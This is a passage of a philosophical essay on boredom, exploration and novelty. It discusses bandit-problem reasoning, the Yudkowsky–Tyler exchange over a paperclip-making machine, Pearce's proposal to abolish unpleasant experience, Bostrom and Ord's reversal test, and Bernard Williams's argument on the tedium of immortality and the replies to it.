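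Geana's thesis also reports an experiment in which people seemed to follow similar reasoning. Twenty participants controlled an archer who faced up to seven waves of enemies and then a leader worth 30 points, whom the archer could shoot at only once. The position of each wave gave a clue to the leader's position, and players learned less from each new wave as the game went on. They could leave a wave at any time and move on to the next. They stayed longer in later waves than in early ones, as Geana's model had predicted. But they had only 150 arrows for the waves, and some may have stayed longer near the end to use up what they had left.

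### When payoffs change

The lake might silt up, or somebody might open a better café in the hills, so the woman couldn't rely on what she had learned centuries ago. A perfect decision-maker in her position would have to keep checking.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two arms. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payoff rises or falls by 1 each turn with equal probability, whether or not anyone pulls it. Its expected payoff stays at 0, so a player who considered only the next turn would never choose it. But there is a 31% chance that it pays more than 1 after four turns, and a 46% chance after 100. If the player checks and finds it paying 8, she can switch to it for as long as it stays high. If she finds it paying less than 1, she goes back to the steady arm. Her information then goes out of date again, so she eventually has to check again.

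The researchers use the example to explain why people grow bored with a task that has not become any worse. The steady arm still pays 1 on the hundredth turn, but the player knows less and less about what she might be missing. Similarly, in Geana's model of exploration, a simulated player that took account of information noticed changes sooner and earned more than one that considered only its immediate reward. The advantage shrank when changes came so fast that what the player learned was out of date almost at once.

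How much someone should explore depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a new activity appears near the lake every 50 days, each with a 1 in 100 chance of improving all the woman's later days by 1 unit, and trying one always loses her 6 units. She should try every one as long as she has more than 600 days left. For nearly her whole life, she will spend a steady 2% of her time exploring and the other 98% repeating the best thing she knows.

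Until the doctor removed it, her satiation was another source of change, and it made alternating between the lake and the hills her best plan. A perfect decision-maker with her tastes would have done the same without being bored. Alternating wasn't exploration, though, because she already knew both places.

### Paperclips and gold mines

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* warns against assuming that every rational being would get bored because it has to explore. He agrees that evolution probably gave people boredom to make them explore, but he thinks people now value novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He argues that boredom is one way of exploring, and that an ideal decision-maker would have more efficient ways.

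Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would use some of its resources to look for better ways to gather raw materials and make paperclips, and the rest to do the gathering and making. At every stage it would repeat the best method it had found. It would do a lot of research at first, then shift toward making paperclips as further research brought smaller improvements. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better for a similar reason, since they have less time left to benefit from a discovery. In the trial example, the woman would stop trying activities with a 1 in 100 chance once she had fewer than 600 days to live.

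The machine might not even need to try things out. Yudkowsky points out that abstract reasoning can be a more efficient way to explore than trial and error. He imagines aliens who spend all their time on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, while machines without consciousness search for a better one. If the woman had such a machine, it could test activities for her and she could avoid the trial days worth only 4. More efficient exploration would justify a more thorough search, but she might never have a new experience unless the machine found something better.

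Tim Tyler, who argued the point with Yudkowsky online, thought this underestimated how widespread boredom would be. He argued that getting stuck in a repetitive loop is a common way to fail at almost any goal, so almost any capable goal-directed system would develop a tendency to avoid it, without programmers having to study human boredom and build it in. His example was a gold-mining machine, which would get bored with unprofitable scientific research but not with digging holes.

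Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation produces nothing like human boredom. Tyler answered that it produces "pure boredom", the kind a perfectly efficient searcher would have, and that human boredom is an approximation suited to creatures with limited resources.

Lai and Robbins's results confirm Tyler's point that an efficient searcher must avoid useless repetition. But the gold-mining machine supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. It gives up research because research is no longer profitable, and then digs holes for as long as there is gold. A person who values novelty might instead give up a profitable mine because she had dug enough holes, and take up unprofitable research because it was interesting. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a professional poker player who should keep to the best known strategy through a year-long losing streak.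 Getting bored with that strategy would be a mistake.

Tyler's position is stronger if the world never stops changing or never runs out of useful discoveries. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays argued that even a paperclip-making machine might face an endless supply of mathematical problems, some of which no general method can solve, so it would have to remain inventive forever. Another objected that perfect play in games tends to be monotonous. Good players use many strategies, but they converge on a few as they approach perfection. Finding the fastest possible route through a video game may be fascinating, but it happens only once, and every later attempt at the record has to follow the same route.

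Neither example settles what would happen outside a game. A machine with intelligent rivals might have to keep inventing, because the rivals would adapt to whatever it did. A machine without rivals might find the best way to make paperclips and have nothing left to discover except a few threats. At technological maturity, people might also be able to prevent most unwelcome changes, which would leave them less to check. Even in a changing world, the most useful amount of exploration may not be the amount people would like. The woman who explored on 2% of her days did exactly as much as her circumstances justified, but many people would find her life repetitive.

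### Exploring, feeling bored and valuing novelty

Tyler and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they use "boredom" for different things. Tyler means a behaviour, the tendency to stop repeating an action that no longer helps and try another. Yudkowsky is describing a value, because he thinks humans want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake. He uses "mid-level" for things such as new games, theories and works of art, which fall between basic processes like breathing and very general activities like thinking. Neither the behaviour nor the value is the same as the unpleasant feeling of boredom.

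Exploration, boredom and a liking for novelty can occur separately. The paperclip-making machine explores without liking novelty, and it need not feel anything. A prisoner in an empty cell may be extremely bored but have nothing to explore. People who walk home by an unfamiliar street may like new things without having been bored by the usual street.

The bandit results, which concern only behaviour, show that a perfect decision-maker would explore just as much as its goals required without needing to feel bored. They can't show that novelty has no terminal value, because a player's goals are given as part of the problem. If the woman values discovery itself, she should count it as part of the reward. Suppose the newness of an untried activity is worth 7 units to her, on top of the 4 she gets from the activity itself. The trial day is then worth 11, one more than the lake, and she should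 choose it even if she is certain it will lead to nothing better.

The Princeton students who left the give-away games early may have valued learning in this way, or they may have left only because the games were unpleasant. These motives would be easier to separate in the woman's case. Suppose a completely reliable machine told her that nothing beyond the lake could improve on her favourite day, and the doctor then removed her capacity to feel bored. She would have nothing useful to find out and no discomfort to escape. If she still wanted to see what was on the far shore, she would want it for its own sake.

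## The case for removing boredom

If a perfect decision-maker would have no need of boredom, perhaps people need not put up with it forever. Three arguments lead to that conclusion. One starts from suffering:

1. Boredom is unpleasant.
2. Unpleasant states are bad for the people in them.
3. People should get rid of a bad state once it has no remaining use.
4. At technological maturity, boredom will have no remaining use.
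5. So people should then get rid of boredom.

Another starts from obsolescence:

1. Boredom was worth having only because it helped people survive and make discoveries.
2. One day people may be able to secure survival and discovery without it.
3. Nobody has a reason to keep a thing whose only value lay in a job that something else now does.
4. So people may one day have no reason to keep boredom.

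The last appeals to consistency:

1. People already avoid or suppress emotions that harm them, and they are right to.
2. Removing boredom would be the same kind of act, only more thorough.
3. So if boredom harms people, they would be right to remove it.

These arguments depend on one another. If boredom is obsolete, we have no reason to keep it, but that alone doesn't give us a reason to remove it. Its unpleasantness does, provided it really has become useless. The argument from consistency is meant for people who accept all this but still feel there is something wrong with editing an emotion.

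### Pearce's case against unpleasant experience

Pearce would abolish every kind of unpleasant experience, including boredom. Part of his case is practical. People spend much of their lives trying to be happy, usually by changing their circumstances, but the improvement seldom lasts. A lottery winner is delighted for a while and then feels much as before, an effect known as the hedonic treadmill. Pearce concludes that anyone who wants lasting happiness should alter the brain mechanisms that return mood to its usual level.

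The rest of his case is moral. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who sees moral value only in reducing or preventing suffering. He admits that, on this view, people would have a duty to end the world if that were the only way to end suffering. Few readers will accept that, but the case against boredom doesn't depend on negative utilitarianism. An ordinary utilitarian, who counts pleasure as well as pain, would also object to a useless discomfort.

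Pearce answers the complaint that people would get bored of being happy all the time by arguing that there are as many ways of being happy as of being wretched, so a happy future need not be monotonous. He also predicts that boredom will be physically impossible within a few generations. In his account, natural selection kept boredom because it was sometimes useful, and boredom depends on the same feedback that makes a drug lose its effect. The brain responds less to a repeated signal in the short term, and nerve cells adjust their receptors over a longer period. Pearce expects people to disable and replace these mechanisms.

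He adds that people can feel that something is new when it isn't. People with jamais vu, the rarer opposite of déjà vu, find even their own kitchen unfamiliar. So engineers could in principle make every second of life feel as thrilling as a first encounter.

A doctor who followed this reply exactly would make three changes to the woman at the lake. He would remove her feeling of boredom, stop her enjoyment from falling with repetition, and make every swim seem new whether or not it was. Pearce's moral case supports only the first change. On her second day, the woman got 5 units of enjoyment instead of 10. An ordinary utilitarian has a moral reason to restore the missing 5, but a negative utilitarian doesn't, because enjoying a swim less than the day before isn't suffering.

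Pearce's evidence doesn't fully support his prediction. He cites brain stimulation as proof that happiness never wears off, although some of Olds's rats slowed down. A better example is iproniazid, a drug that doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, and according to Pearce they developed no tolerance to this effect. If so, a drug can lift people's mood without the brain counteracting the effect. But the patients may still have tired of particular things, such as a favourite record.

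Contented people might also stop improving their world. Pearce addresses this worry in *Objections*, one of his later replies to critics. He thinks even a badly flawed paradise would be far better than the present, and remarks that getting stuck in paradise is "precisely what some of us are after". He also thinks people who leave their brains alone can get stuck too, and he expects raised dopamine to lower the risk by making people interested in more things. The evidence linking dopamine to novelty is more mixed than he implies.

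In BLTC's *Utopian Neuroscience*, a talk from 2008, Pearce also concedes that a civilisation that engineered itself for serene, meditative bliss might never change again. He suggests that planners who dislike this prospect should promote a kind of well-being that comes with curiosity and a desire to explore. So Pearce wants to make boredom impossible, but he doesn't want to remove the drive for novelty and might strengthen it.

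### *Utopic Nightmares*

The arguments from obsolescence and consistency both appear in *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay grants that boredom was useful, partly because it drove scientific progress. But the benefits of further progress might one day be smaller than the harm boredom does. People could then remove boredom, or give everyone control over when to feel it. The essay acknowledges that this will sound alarming, but points out that people already manage their emotions by leaving company that makes them miserable or communities that keep them angry.

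The author also foresees the objection that complete control over one's emotions would remove surprise, and with it much of what makes life exciting. If that were true, people could edit themselves again to enjoy a life without surprises just as much.

The essay then applies the same reasoning to everything else about people. Once parents can give a child an ideal body, it seems unfair for some children to have a worse one, so all should have the same ideal genes. All should have the best possible upbringing too, and chance should play no part in their adult lives. But genes and upbringing shape personality, interests and skills, so if everyone has the best of both, everyone will be the same in body and mind.

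The author admits to feeling some horror at this thought, but stands by it. A reasonably clever visitor from the past would be horrified by the present, and might still agree that life had improved. Each step towards the identical people may look right on its own, and letting nature make people unhappy when one could prevent it might itself be a great wrong.

Several commenters disputed that the best people would all be identical. One asked why people couldn't differ in harmless ways. The author thought it unlikely that two different designs would be exactly equally good, but agreed that people need not be identical if several designs tied for best. Another suggested that people like having friends who aren't copies of themselves, so a mixed population might be happier than a uniform one.

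Suppose that people of type A have 10 units of happiness a day, people of type B have 9, and anyone with friends of the other type gains another 2. A population with half of each would average 11.5, while type A alone would average 10, so even somebody who cared only about happiness would choose the mixture. The author replied that people could produce the extra happiness directly, so everyone could be type A and have 12 units without needing a friend of type B. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 2 units are worth as much without the friends.

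A uniform population might also be very vulnerable to a new disease. The author accepted this as a good reason not to try this now or soon, but thought that a society with enough knowledge, or an artificial intelligence looking after it, could handle such threats. The author also conceded that a varied population of slightly less perfect people would be better if people value diversity for its own sake, but suspected that people mostly value it for what it brings.

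In several of these exchanges, commenters named something people would miss, and the author proposed changing people so they wouldn't miss it. But engineers could just as easily make people who adore novelty as people who never want any, and both would be satisfied, so their satisfaction can't settle which kind to make. The author needs a standard that stays fixed while everything else changes, and the essay's standard is mostly happiness. One commenter rejected that standard. When the author asked whether the commenter would accept a way of feeling the thrill of discovery directly if the world ran out of new truths, the commenter said no and would prefer to die.

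Removing boredom wouldn't by itself make people identical, because they could still differ in everything else. The essay's conclusion follows only if people optimise every trait by a single measure. But someone who wants to remove boredom only because people would be happier without it has the same reason to remove every other trait that makes one person less happy than another. To avoid the essay's conclusion, she has to name something besides happiness that matters.

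### Would more boredom be better?

People may reject such changes because they are used to themselves as they are. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates it with a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Unless the two groups happened to have opposite tastes, many customers preferred their service because they already had it.

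To check for this bias, Bostrom and Ord would ask someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would be good to change it in the other. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. This is true of few levels, so she owes an explanation, and if she has none, she may be biased. Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, and one worry they list is that cleverer people would get bored more quickly. They think the check also works for proposals to improve emotional well-being.

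Suppose the woman at the lake usually gets bored with an activity after two hours. Someone who thinks it would be bad if she lasted three hours, but not good if she lasted only one, must explain why two hours is exactly right. A critic who thinks people are too easily amused could welcome the change to one hour and so pass the test. Some people are restless within minutes and others can fish all day, so a defender of the present level of boredom should also say whose level she means.

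Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for a large change than for a small one, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best level than a narrow range is. This limits how much the test supports the doctor, who offers to remove boredom altogether. If the woman is at 50 on a scale from 0 (never bored) to 100, and her best level is 30, moving her to 40 would help, but moving her to 0 might leave her worse off than she was. A person who can't explain why 50 is best should be willing to consider less boredom, but she need not agree to remove it entirely.

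Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version, the double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply gives everyone mild brain damage, and people take a permanent treatment that makes up for it. Many years later the poison disappears, which leaves them cleverer than they were at the start. Putting the poison back would be absurd. People have ended up where they would have been if they had taken the treatment without being poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking it then would have been good too.

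Suppose that the poison halves the time people take to get bored, and the treatment doubles it. When the poison disappears, people take twice as long to get bored as they did before the poisoning. Many would be pleased, and it is hard to imagine them voting to restore the poison, so there is a good case for a moderate reduction in boredom. But if the same thing happened ten times, someone who used to get bored after two hours would last 2,048 hours, or about 85 days. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar series of poisonings for intelligence and ask at which point people should keep the brain damage. That question is difficult to answer for intelligence, but with boredom, a sensible person might well stop some time before the tenth round.

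### The reply from evolution

A defender of the present level of boredom might argue that evolution would have changed it if ancestors who got bored slightly sooner or later had left more descendants, so it is probably close to the best. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, but only if the trait plays the same part in life as it did in prehistory, its advantages and disadvantages have not changed, evolution has had enough time to find the best level, and the trait affects people's well-being in the same way as it once affected their chances of having descendants.

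Boredom may well satisfy the condition about time, since animals have always had to choose between staying put and exploring. It doesn't meet the other conditions well. Boredom that once led people to leave an exhausted berry patch now interrupts their homework. Exploring is less dangerous than it was, so people could safely get bored sooner than their ancestors did. But modern life also requires long concentration on abstract material, as Bostrom and Ord mention, which would be easier if people got bored later. The best level of boredom has probably changed, but it isn't obvious whether it is now higher or lower.

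The condition about well-being is the hardest to meet. If a restless man left more children than his contented brother, evolution would have favoured restlessness however little he enjoyed it. So even if evolution had set the amount of boredom perfectly, it would have done so for reproduction, not well-being. The reply gives no reason to think that the present amount would be best for the people who feel it at technological maturity, when machines can do the exploring.

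It is a better argument for caution before then, because a trait with a long history may have functions that nobody has noticed. Bostrom made this point to Power in *The End of Suffering* (2006), a magazine article about Pearce's ideas. He agreed that a huge amount of suffering is unnecessary, but pointed out that all emotions have a natural function. Someone who could no longer feel pain would need another system to make her pull her hand off a hot stove, and he thought psychological pain would be much harder to replace.

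The article also contains an objection to the premise that boredom will have no remaining use. Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist, predicted that a society of perfectly happy people would lose out to one that kept its citizens less happy and more driven. Pearce replied that very happy people are hard to dominate, and that low-ranking rats given Prozac stop submitting to others. Charlton accepted that happy people can be driven, but still expected the other society to win. If he is right, a country might need restless citizens for as long as its rivals had them. The premise is therefore secure only in a world that has dealt with such rivalry, which Bostrom's assumption of good government is meant to ensure.

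### When boredom is worth having

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists boredom as a displeasure, along with agony and anxiety. For a hedonist, every minute of it is bad in itself, whatever else is available. Boredom can still be worth having. On her second day at the lake, the woman would gain 3 units by leaving for the hills. If boredom takes away 1 unit and makes her go, she is 2 units better off than without it. A prisoner in an empty cell loses the same unit and gains nothing from it.

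It would make sense, then, to remove the prisoner's boredom but keep the woman's, at least until something else would reliably prompt her to go to the hills. *Utopic Nightmares* mentions control over boredom as an alternative to removal, and control would allow this selective relief. The woman could switch boredom off for a long flight and on again when she landed. But if a friend always invited her to the hills at the right time, her boredom would only cause discomfort, and a hedonist would have no reason to keep it.

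People who aren't hedonists may think that some painful feelings are worth having even when they are useless. Pearce comes close to this view. In *Utopian Neuroscience*, he says that if he fell under a bus, he would want the accident to diminish his friends' well-being, because otherwise he could hardly think of them as friends, but he would not want them to suffer. This is a weaker reason to keep boredom than to keep grief, since people seldom owe it to anyone to be bored.

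The example does weaken the argument from consistency. A woman who works hard to control her temper may refuse a pill that would stop her mourning her father. She judges each emotion separately, so working on her temper doesn't commit her to removing boredom or any other emotion. Many people also distinguish between leaving an unpleasant situation and changing how they respond to it. In a poll that Power cites, 72% of people said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects, though presumably most of them still avoid situations that bore them.

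Such refusals can look foolish later. According to Power, Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because the city's leaders regarded pain as an intended punishment for original sin, a ban hardly anyone would now defend. But an anaesthetic wears off, and the patient can feel pain again. The comparison therefore favours switching boredom off when it serves no purpose over permanently removing the capacity for it.

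### Would better surroundings be enough?

People might avoid boredom without having their minds altered. In *against against boredom*, another discussion on LessWrong, a commenter points out that a world where nothing painful happened would be free of pain, even if its inhabitants could still feel it. Similarly, people in a world full of interesting things would have little reason to be bored. The commenter thinks unrestricted internet access is usually enough already.

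Pearce disagrees. He predicts that even in virtual worlds where everybody can have whatever they want, boredom would still surface from time to time, because people's expectations would rise and the hedonic treadmill would continue. Nobody has tested this, but the Princeton slot-machine study gives it a little support, since players found the game more boring when they had something better to look forward to. In a world with more delights, each might seem duller by comparison.

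But those students had to finish the game before they could move on. The woman at the lake is free to leave, and two activities are enough to keep her enjoyment at 8 or more every day. If she goes to the hills before she starts to tire of the lake, she may never be bored. People bored by a dull job or an empty cell often need a way out more than a change to their brains.

Over several thousand years she might exhaust everything worth doing. One commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* thought this impossible, much like the reader who thought a paperclip-making machine might never run out of mathematics. The author wondered whether endless mathematics would be any more exciting than working out more digits of pi. The commenter replied that one procedure yields every digit of pi, while some other problems will always take new ideas. This answers the comparison with pi, but it doesn't show that the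 supply of interesting problems is endless.

If good surroundings can keep her interested, she will hardly ever suffer from boredom. Keeping the capacity for it would then do her almost no harm, so the argument from suffering is much weaker. The case for removing it is strongest when her surroundings can't keep her interested, either because she can't leave them or because nothing is left that she wants to do.

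### Satiation and the novelty drive

All three arguments are about an unpleasant feeling, so they don't transfer easily to the other things a doctor might remove. Satiation isn't unpleasant in itself. A quartet that gives less pleasure at the fortieth hearing may still give some. Removing satiation would raise the woman's average from 9 units to 10, but justifying that requires the further premise that people should have more enjoyment when they can get it. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a reason to increase pleasure, and a person can accept the argument from suffering without it.

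The argument from consistency is stronger for satiation than for boredom. People already fight satiation, and nobody thinks they are tampering with human nature. They save a favourite record for special occasions, or stay away from a beloved restaurant for a few months so they will enjoy it again. A doctor who could give them the same pleasure without the wait would be helping them do something they already do.

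None of the arguments gives much reason to remove the novelty drive. Wanting to see the far shore may be a pleasure, and if the wish starts to hurt because the woman can't get there, somebody can lend her a boat. The argument from obsolescence would apply only if people wanted new experiences solely as a means to something else. The LessWrong essay takes roughly this view, suggesting that people value new experiences because they would be bored without them. If so, the drive would have no purpose once boredom was gone. But this doesn't explain why people take an unfamiliar street home when they aren't tired of the usual one. People also don't ordinarily treat curiosity as a harmful emotion. Parents stop a child from exploring electric sockets, but very few wish the child had no desire to explore.

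## Bernard Williams on boredom in an endless life

The case for removing boredom looked strongest for someone who had run out of things she wanted to do. In *The Makropulos Case* (Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would reach this point, and that removing the boredom would not be a remedy. The essay began as a lecture in a series on the immortality of the soul, but Williams chose to speak about why it is good that people are not immortal.

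Williams takes his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos is a singer who took an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for 300 years, and she can now take another dose. But singing and silence have become the same to her, and she is bored, indifferent and cold. She refuses the elixir and dies. Williams concludes that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

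Elina's life was long but not endless. According to IEET, the website of a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects that Williams's argument applies equally to a very long life, so it isn't really about immortality. If Scheffler is right, the argument also applies to the woman at the lake, who may live for several thousand years.

### Desires that give a reason to live

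Many desires depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A man with toothache wants to see a dentist next week only because he expects to be alive then with a sore tooth. He wouldn't stay alive for the sake of the appointment. Williams calls a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on this assumption. If the man wants to see his daughter grow up, he has a reason to go on living. Williams gives the example of a person who considers suicide and decides against it. Some desire must have led him to that decision, and it can't be one he has only if he stays alive.

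Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, explain that for Williams these desires make up a person's character, because they are what she takes her life to be about. They set out his argument as a dilemma, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In an endless life, a person's character either stays the same or keeps changing.
2. If it stays the same, she eventually satisfies all her categorical desires, and what remains is tedious repetition.
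3. If it changes enough to prevent this, her later life no longer offers what she now wants to live for.
4. So she has no reason now to want an endless life.

To see what the premise about a changing character means, suppose that in 2,000 years the woman at the lake has become a contented accountant who dislikes water and can't bear string quartets. Williams can accept that she is the same person, since she has the same body. But he also requires that the future life be suitably related to the aims she now has in wanting to survive, and the accountant's life contains none of the swimming or music she wanted more of.

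She might change gradually, though, with each new interest growing out of the last. Tanyi and Karlander defend Williams against this reply with his later theory of reasons. In that theory, a person has reason to pursue only what she already cares about or could come to care about by a "sound deliberative route", which they understand as rational deliberation. Religious conversion doesn't qualify, so before Saul became Paul on the road to Damascus, he couldn't have found a reason to live in the prospect of Paul's religious life. It also wouldn't help if the woman wanted to keep turning into new people, whoever they were, because they would be strangers to her.

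Gradual change looks more promising if she decides every few centuries whether to carry on, instead of choosing eternity once. Each time, she could base the choice on what she cared about by then. Tanyi and Karlander reply that Williams thought every character has some rigid parts, which people discover when they cannot bring themselves to do something. They admit that nobody knows how rigid these parts are. They also mention that Elijah Millgram disputes an assumption behind the dilemma, that someone who leaves her deepest desires behind is no longer the same person. A woman who wanted to become a nun at 20 and is happy running a business at 50 may well agree with Millgram.

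### What the doctor could change for Elina

If the doctor from the lake removed only Elina's unpleasant feeling of boredom, she would still be indifferent and cold. She would no longer mind that nothing mattered to her, but she would have no more reason than before to drink the elixir. Her boredom, as Williams describes it, includes the loss of her categorical desires, and making that loss painless wouldn't restore them.

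Removing satiation early in her life would have done more. Cryonics (1991), a magazine for people who hope to have their bodies frozen and revived, similarly suggested in a reply to Williams that drugs might keep repeated experiences fresh. Elina could then have enjoyed singing at 342 as much as she did at 42. If she wanted to live in order to sing, she would still have had a reason to live. But some desires end because people achieve what they wanted. If she had lived to sing at the emperor's court, that ambition would have ended with her first performance there, even if she enjoyed singing as much as ever.

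So the operation can prevent tedium for people who live for activities they can continue. It also seems to avoid the problem of a changing character. The woman at the lake wants to go on swimming, hearing music and seeing her friends, and she does so after the operation. If anything, she changes less than she would have without it.

Tanyi and Karlander list brain surgery among the things that Williams would not count as a sound deliberative route. This rules out an operation that gives the woman a new passion, but not one that stops her existing passions from fading. If the doctor proposed to give her a passion for accountancy, the pleasure she would later take in it would give her no reason to live now. But she can decide to have her existing passions preserved because she already loves music, much as a pianist might have surgery on his hands because he already wants to play.

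The result is different for a woman who lives for discovery. If the doctor removed her drive for novelty and left her contented at the lake, he would take away a categorical desire, and her future would not be the one she had hoped for. Williams's dilemma therefore gives her a reason to refuse that change.

### Not noticing and not reflecting

Williams foresaw that someone might try to imagine an endless life without the boredom. He grants that this would be reasonable if boredom were only a disagreeable side effect of such a life. But he thinks boredom is "almost perceptual", a way of registering how little a person's surroundings now offer her, and that "not being bored can be a sign of not noticing, or not reflecting, enough". Someone who loses her boredom is less aware of her circumstances, which are no better than before.

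An ordinary party shows what he means. One guest is bored because the host has told the same three stories all evening. Another is quite happy because he has been looking at the fish tank and hasn't heard a word. His contentment is no evidence that the conversation was any good. Williams's argument against removing boredom can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Boredom can be a correct response to how little an activity offers a person.
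2. Removing a correct response doesn't improve the thing that provoked it.
3. In an endless life, a self-aware person with a settled character would be right to be bored.
4. So removing her boredom would leave her life as poor as before and make her less aware of its poverty.

The conclusion follows most clearly if the doctor reduces what the woman knows. Williams imagines someone keeping an immortal man content by removing the awareness that would remind him of other times, interests and possibilities. Erasing the woman's memories of her earlier swims would remove part of that awareness.

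Removing her satiation would not, since she would still remember every swim, and it is hard to name anything she has failed to notice. Williams might answer that she knows how often she has swum there without appreciating what that means, as a man may know that a joke was cruel and feel no discomfort at it. But he would then be assuming that the 9,000th swim really does deserve boredom. His remark about noticing doesn't settle whether a life can be dull when nobody finds it dull.

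In the same remark, Williams says that boredom can also come from not noticing, understanding or appreciating enough, which critics of the operation may overlook. A child at a chess match is bored because he can't see what the players are threatening. If the doctor gave the woman a finer ear, she would be less bored because she would hear real differences between two performances of the same quartet, and Williams's argument gives her no reason to refuse that change.

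Williams also considers activities so absorbing that boredom never arises, such as endless intellectual inquiry. He suspects that this picture only hides the same loss of awareness. Thinking may fulfil a philosopher who could have been doing other things, but Williams doubts that it still would if it were all the philosopher could do or imagine doing. This doubt applies most strongly to a mind that can attend to only one thing. It applies less to the woman at the lake, who can still imagine an afternoon in the hills and remember the afternoons she spent there.

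### Pleasures that recover

The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in a 1994 article, "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad". He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Somebody who climbs a mountain only to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights may be delighted at the top and never want to climb it again. Good meals and music are repeatable pleasures, because people want them again after a while. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks that Williams treats all pleasures as self-exhausting. Fischer argues that nobody has shown that repeatable pleasures must run out if people space them properly and don't repeat them obsessively or mechanically.

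*Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) also questions the assumption that people need new experiences to avoid boredom. Fischer gives his own short account in *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (Big Questions Online, 2014), where he adds that projects such as reading might never end, because people would write new novels while an immortal reader was getting through the old ones. If she read 50 novels a year and writers produced more than 50 good ones, she would never catch up.

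The woman at the lake already follows a version of Fischer's advice when she alternates between the lake and the hills. If both pleasures always recover completely, she can continue indefinitely and hardly needs the doctor.

Complete recovery is a strong assumption over thousands of years. Suppose that each visit permanently removes a thousandth of a fresh lake day's remaining value. She would never notice this in an ordinary lifetime of yearly visits, but after about 700 visits the day would be worth 5 units instead of 10, and after 3,000 it would be worth 0.5. Longer gaps would delay the decline without preventing it. We don't know whether favourite pleasures fade like this, because nobody has lived long enough to find out.

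If they do, Fischer's reply implies that the operation is permissible as well as useful. Someone who thinks the woman could reasonably enjoy the lake for ever if her pleasure in it always recovered has little reason to object when a doctor restores that pleasure. Mortality Matters, a podcast on death and meaning, draws from Fischer's discussion the idea that repetition can't exhaust the value of something good in itself. If that is true, a woman who has tired of the quartet is missing some of its value, and removing her satiation would help her appreciate it.

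Fischer's warning against mechanical repetition complicates this. He may mean only that pleasures fade if people don't space them out, in which case the operation would make the spacing unnecessary. But if he thinks a varied life is better even when a monotonous one would be equally pleasant, the operation has a drawback, because it would remove one of the main things that made her vary her days.

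### Being bored with everything

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, which is boredom with a particular thing, such as a commuter's train, from habitual boredom, the lasting boredom with life in general that Elina has. Repetition easily explains why the commuter tires of his train, but it doesn't follow that enough repetition will make him tire of everything. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams has given no persuasive argument that an immortal person must be bored.

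Another explanation of habitual boredom, from psychology, is that some people are prone to it. Post45's *Bored As Hell* uses research on this trait to answer Williams. If a person's temperament matters more than how much she has already done, one immortal might be bored at 30 and another still fascinated at 3,000. But psychologists have studied only people with ordinary lifespans. Temperament may explain who gets bored within 80 years but explain little about what happens after 342. Tanyi and Karlander also reject Bortolotti and Nagasawa's objection, although they think Williams is wrong for other reasons.

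This reply makes the operation unnecessary for anyone who isn't prone to habitual boredom, and makes it look like treatment for anyone who is. A man who finds every book, meal and conversation equally dull would be just as bored if they were better, so his boredom isn't a response to their quality. Williams's objection gives no reason to keep that sort of boredom. It would give a reason to keep Elina's only if she had exhausted what life could offer her, and a doctor who met her at 342 would find it hard to tell whether she had done so or was ill.

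### Forgetting and wanting again

Bruckner, in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, relies on the familiar facts that people forget and that old desires return. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes the general idea as recycling categorical desires. A woman who learned Portuguese to read a favourite poet might forget the language over four centuries and then set out to learn it again. Another might give up painting for 200 years, remember it perfectly well, and then want to paint again.

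If ordinary minds renew themselves in this way, they don't need a doctor to do it for them. Williams's remark about noticing would give him no ground for objecting to the painter, because she has lost no awareness. The reader of Portuguese has lost some, however, and Williams might say that her enthusiasm depends on the loss.

Williams would have to avoid an objection that also applies to ordinary forgetting. Everyone forgets most of the lunches they have eaten, but few people think this makes today's lunch a delusion. The reader of Portuguese may also have kept a diary, or still know in a general way that she has studied the language before. A doctor who erased every trace of an earlier experience, and left her believing she was having it for the first time, would take away much more. Bruckner's reply therefore lends support to an operation that would revive an old desire and leave her memory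 alone, as happened naturally to the painter, but it doesn't excuse the doctor's erasure, which remains open to Williams's objection.

### Curiosity and the way out

Tanyi and Karlander think Williams's real mistake was to overlook curiosity. 1000-Word Philosophy gives a similar example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works and never finishes finding out. Mortality Matters accepts that some projects have no end but argues that Fischer overestimates how many, since true immortals would have unlimited time to complete the rest.

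If curiosity is what saves a long life from tedium, the doctor's choice between the two changes matters a great deal. He could remove the scientist's unpleasant feelings during a dull week of measurements without affecting her reason for living. If he removed her novelty drive, he might bring about the condition Williams feared, a long life with nothing left to make her want to continue it, and without boredom she would have no warning of it.

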